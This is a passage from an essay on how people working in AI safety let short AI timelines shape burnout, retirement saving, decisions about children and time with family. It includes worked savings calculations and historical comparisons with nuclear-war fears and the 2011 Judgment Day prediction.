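| Fear of a near catastrophe | The same people feel worse when their forecast moves earlier and better when it moves later |
| Loss of hope | Strain follows how likely people think success is, even when the date stays the same |
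| Moral stakes | People working on factory farming feel as guilty about resting as people working on AI |
| A social life made up of colleagues | People who live and work with others in the field find it harder to switch off than people with the same views elsewhere |
| Insecure jobs | Fellows on short contracts are worse off than permanent staff with the same forecast |

A single survey can't show whether short timelines cause strain. An anxious person may be more likely to believe an early date, and people who expect AI soon may also take less secure jobs. Researchers would need to survey the same people every few months about their forecasts, how likely they think a catastrophe is, their sleep, working hours, job security and friendships, and include a standard measure of burnout. A team that started in early 2025 could have seen forecasts shift to later dates in 2025 and earlier dates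 in 2026, and checked whether people's health changed with them.

To test whether a frightening report increases burnout among safety researchers, a study would need a comparison group, because an election or a fall in the stock market could upset everyone at once. Machine learning postdocs who don't work on safety would be a good choice, since they have similar skills and also worry about finding permanent jobs. If burnout rose from 50% to 60% among safety researchers after the report, and from 50% to 54% among the postdocs, the report could account for about 6 percentage points of the rise.

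Greenberg's sample was much too small for this. A single survey would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%. Following the same people over time would reduce that number, but AI safety had only about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, so a large part of the field would have to take part.

The writer who had spent the summer at Constellation planned a smaller project for the autumn, interviewing people in AI safety and, where possible, some of their partners, relatives, old friends and former colleagues. Interviews can't measure the effect of a forecast, but someone who knew a researcher before they worried about AI may be able to say whether the researcher already struggled to take weekends off. A larger study should also keep contacting people after they leave the field, because it would underestimate burnout if it left out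 those who quit because of it.

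## Savings, children and other private decisions

People in the field also make private decisions because of AI, such as whether to save for old age or have a child. If the forecast behind such a decision is wrong, they and their families suffer most of the consequences.

The best-known example is from *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024), a memoir set in London about becoming worried about AI. At a party in the summer of 2022, a cheerful alignment researcher told Tobes that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The title overstates this account, which is also second-hand. Tobes wrote it down about 18 months later and warned of a so-so memory.

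Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to save less too. In a later exchange with a reader, Tobes admitted worrying that the group was deluding itself. Tobes wondered if it attracted people who were obsessed with abstract predictions and had learned in unhappy childhoods to distrust the powerful, and if those people then made one another more afraid. But Tobes also found the danger more believable when feeling calm, which is some evidence that fear wasn't the only cause of the belief.

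The memoir describes strange preparations that turned out to be sensible. In early 2020, a housemate who read online rationality forums filled his cupboard with soup. His housemates rolled their eyes, and an accomplished government economist told Tobes that the new virus was mostly media hype. The forums could still be wrong about AI.

### Who has stopped saving

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, hasn't paid into a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for about ten years. Gioino (2026) reported in October, in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that Soares told a podcast he doesn't save for retirement and thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left. Short timelines can't fully explain why he doesn't save, because he stopped around 2016, when few people expected AGI within a few years. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone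 before they retire has little reason to save, even if they expect that to be 25 years away.

Kokotajlo has gone further and is spending what he has. He said he had less money each year than the year before, according to a report by Rob Price that Huxiu republished in Chinese as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026). Others have only expressed worry. When Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, he wrote, according to Fortune (2025), that he wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family or retire, but he didn't say he had stopped saving.

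TBPN Digest's *Is the American Dream Obsolete?* (2026) mentions reports that people at Anthropic skip their 401(k) contributions because they expect AI to make retirement savings irrelevant. The evidence is weak because the digest names nobody. The digest also says that company valuations had risen from under $10 billion to $500 billion in a few years. Employees with valuable shares may have far more saved than most people, even if they skip their 401(k) contributions.

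People can also stop saving because they're optimistic. Fortune reported that in January 2026 Elon Musk told people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots would end scarcity. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) replied that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics, although she is optimistic about AI and has invested accordingly.

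Many people in the field still save. Several people who replied to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *No one in my org puts money in their pension* said they were still paying into their pensions. But one regretted every dollar in their Australian pension after Google released Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024. Their median date for advanced AI had hardly moved, but they had become much less willing to believe it could take a very long time.

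On 18 November 2026, after the latest forecasts, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two replies favoured saving. One person was being more careful with money than before because they thought the world was about to get weird and wanted to be able to get through the worst of it.

### What a 30% chance of useless money is worth

If someone invests $1,000 for 20 years at 5% a year above inflation, it grows to about $2,650. If there is a 30% chance that money will be useless by then, because everyone is dead or nearly everything is free, the expected useful amount falls to about $1,860. That's still much more than the $1,000 they could spend today. The risk has the same effect as lowering the yearly return from 5% to 3.1%, and it would have to reach 62% before the expected amount fell below $1,000.

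*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* offers a simple rule of multiplying what you would normally save by the chance that transformative AI won't arrive before you retire. Someone who would normally save 15% of their income and sees a 30% chance of transformative AI before retirement would save 10.5%. The forum post's early calculations suggested saving somewhat more than the rule gives.

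How much more depends on how badly someone wants to avoid being poor. The table uses a standard economic model in which a person divides their income between spending now and in retirement. The third column is for someone who values an extra dollar half as much when they have twice as much to spend. The more cautious person in the last column values that extra dollar only an eighth as much, so running short in retirement is far worse for them.

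| Chance that savings will be useful | Forum rule | Moderately cautious | Very cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 70% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 9.4% |

In the model, the very cautious person should save more than 60% of the usual amount even with an 80% chance that the money will be useless. One of the people who answered Annapurna made the same argument without the model, saying that someone who thinks they will probably be dead within two years should still prepare for the one-in-five chance that they won't be, since they could then live for decades.

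People who stop saving because they expect AI to arrive soon can start again if it doesn't. Suppose a 30-year-old plans to save $10,000 a year until 65, again with a 5% return. After a three-year pause, they could reach the same total by saving about $12,000 a year. After a ten-year pause like Soares's, they would need to save about $18,900 a year. A short pause is therefore fairly cheap if AI arrives later than expected, provided the person does start saving again and can still earn a salary. They would also lose any matching contributions from their employer during the pause.

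Money in American retirement accounts is easier to withdraw than many people think. Forum users pointed out that someone with a Roth account, which is funded with taxed income, can usually take out their own contributions early. One user thought a Roth account was better than ordinary taxable savings even for someone certain the world would end by 2030.

### If wages disappear

All this assumes that money will be worth either the usual amount or nothing. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that it could be worth more. Today, rich people who want to get something done have to find talented workers, who are rare, hard to recognise and often not very interested in money. If AI can do the work, money buys results directly, and people who live on wages lose their income.

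Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that money becomes useless, a 50% chance that life goes on much as before, and a 20% chance that AI replaces most workers and governments don't make up for the lost wages. If a saved dollar is worth three times as much as usual in the last case, its average value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 times the usual amount, so this person should save slightly more because of AI. The result depends entirely on these invented numbers. If a saved dollar were worth less than 2.5 times as much in the last case, they should save less than usual.

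The retirement post gives a reason to expect a fairly low multiple. Savings would probably grow quickly during such a transition while the cost of living fell, so a small amount might be enough. One reader planned to buy shares in AI companies as a hedge against losing work to AI, which makes sense if those companies profit from replacing workers. The shares are a much weaker hedge against AI falling short of expectations.

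### Whether to have children

Delaying a child is harder to make up for than delaying a pension payment. Jurkovic, whose AI forecasts have returned to 2027, hoped to raise a family in a world like today's but now expects he won't. In *Mourning a life without AI*, he writes that AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. Even a good outcome wouldn't give him what he wanted, because he expects it to change the world beyond recognition, and he doesn't want a simulated family.

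One reader told him he had a more than 90% chance of being able to raise children in a fairly normal way if he tried. She turned out to give superintelligence only about a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, so their disagreement was mostly about AI. But other readers who feared a catastrophe also thought he could have children. One of them wanted one more child to love even if the catastrophe came. A different reader thought it was wrong to create someone you expect to die young.

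The timing of the danger matters as well as its size. If there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone before a child turns 18, the child has an even chance of growing up, whenever in those years the catastrophe would come. But parents may value every year of childhood, whether or not the child reaches adulthood. On average, the child can expect to live 10.5 of the 18 years if the catastrophe would come at age three, and 16.5 if it would come at 15. A short timeline therefore makes the decision to have a child harder even for people who don't think a short life is wasted.

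In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise says it seems clear to her that a reasonably happy life cut short is better than no life. Her older children, when asked, said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. A parent who answered *Would you have a baby in 2024?* had assumed that a child wouldn't be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she felt it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day, and she later became pregnant with her second. Parents who already love their children are unlikely to say they regret having them, so these accounts won't reassure everyone.

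In another forum discussion, someone said they hadn't had a second child because their estimated chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%. They also thought a child would interfere with their work on AI risk. Someone else, who had worked at MIRI for about four years and considered themselves among the most pessimistic forecasters, was having a child that year. A third person advised anyone who wanted children to hurry, partly because older children need less attention and parents might have little to spare once AI changed the world quickly. This person didn't say whether they had done so themselves.

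People who already have children can't avoid the question by waiting. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, Hutchinson (2026) wrote that nothing about AI frightened her as much as the thought that her son might not reach adulthood. A friend comforted her by pointing out that AI would lengthen his life on average, because it could extend it so much if things went well. She also knew someone who struggled with ordinary decisions about the future because they could no longer picture being a parent at each stage of a child's life. By September 2026, the fear had spread well beyond the field. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described a mother who stopped abruptly in the street as she read the warnings on her phone after dropping her children off at school.

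### Time with other people

Short AI timelines can lead people to spend either more or less time with loved ones. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a forum user whose forecast had shortened by about 20 years was still saving for retirement, but also spending more freely and throwing more parties with loved ones. Another spent two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their wife and child lived in Boston. With the 30-year timeline they had held in 2019, they would probably have tried to settle in Boston, even if they got less done. This is unusually good evidence of a forecast's effect because the person says what they would have done with a longer timeline.

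One of Jurkovic's readers told their parents to take better care of their health, presumably so they would live long enough to benefit from new medicine. Jurkovic gave his close family a PowerPoint presentation on AGI.

The most extreme cases come from Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, which Huxiu translated. A researcher who asked to be called Henry thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He had sworn off dating to concentrate on preventing this and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. He was also planning to build a shelter against engineered diseases from a pressurised tent and air filters, for less than $10,000 including three years of food. The shelter is a kind of saving, and makes sense only if he thinks there's a fair chance of surviving the disaster. According to Huxiu's summary, Elmore's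 marriage ended because of disagreements over AI risk. This could happen even if a couple agreed on when advanced AI would arrive, because they could still disagree about how dangerous it would be.

### RAND's pension plan and the end of the world in 2011

The risk of nuclear war also led some experts to give up on pensions. Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled that he and another young analyst hadn't joined its generous retirement plan. They didn't think they would live to collect the money, but Ellsberg lived to 92 and died in 2023.

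He would have done better to join. But his long life doesn't show that he overestimated the danger. If nuclear war had a 50% chance of killing him before retirement, he still had a 50% chance of reaching it without that pension. Wise also says that in the 1980s a friend's parents asked their priest whether they could have a child despite the risk of nuclear war, and the priest said yes.

Ned Augenblick and colleagues ran a closer test of belief with followers of Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster who predicted that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the researchers offered some of them a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. They made the same offer to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the world to end but had no date for it. *The Economics of Faith* (2016) reports that nearly all of Camping's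 followers preferred $5 immediately to even $500 after the date. The Adventists would generally wait for a few dollars more.

Someone who takes $5 now over $500 in four weeks is acting as if there's less than a 1% chance of being able to use the later money. Even the most alarming AI forecasts imply a much higher chance than that. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of a dangerous superintelligence within a year. If he spread that risk evenly over the year, and money became useless the moment such a system appeared, he should still prefer anything above about $5.16 in four weeks to $5 now.

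AI forecasts also cover many years and change with the evidence. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates for superintelligence later by August 2025, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Changing a date isn't enough to show good judgement, because Camping also announced a new one after May 2011. But unlike Camping, the AI forecasters publish measurements and models that other people can check, and they have moved their dates in both directions.

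An essay from the Social Science Research Council argues that AI warnings should matter less to policy because they so closely resemble older prophecies of the apocalypse. The resemblance is a good reason to ask why people find the story attractive, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether a particular AI system can escape human control.

Private sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than public warnings. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, many people assumed that his warning was publicity for AI companies or for himself. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, answered that researchers had been making the same argument since at least 2008, before they had AI companies to promote. He thinks they mean it, though he finds the idea too silly to believe himself. Soares's ten years without saving support Goedecke's view that they are sincere, because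 not saving would cost Soares a lot if he were wrong. People at Anthropic who skip pension contributions provide much weaker support, since they may own shares worth far more than a pension.

A researcher who stops saving shows that they believe their forecast, as Camping's followers believed his, but adds nothing to the evidence for it. If everyone in the office Tobes heard about took the minimum pension after talking to the same colleagues, an outsider would learn hardly more about AI from their choices than from one person's.
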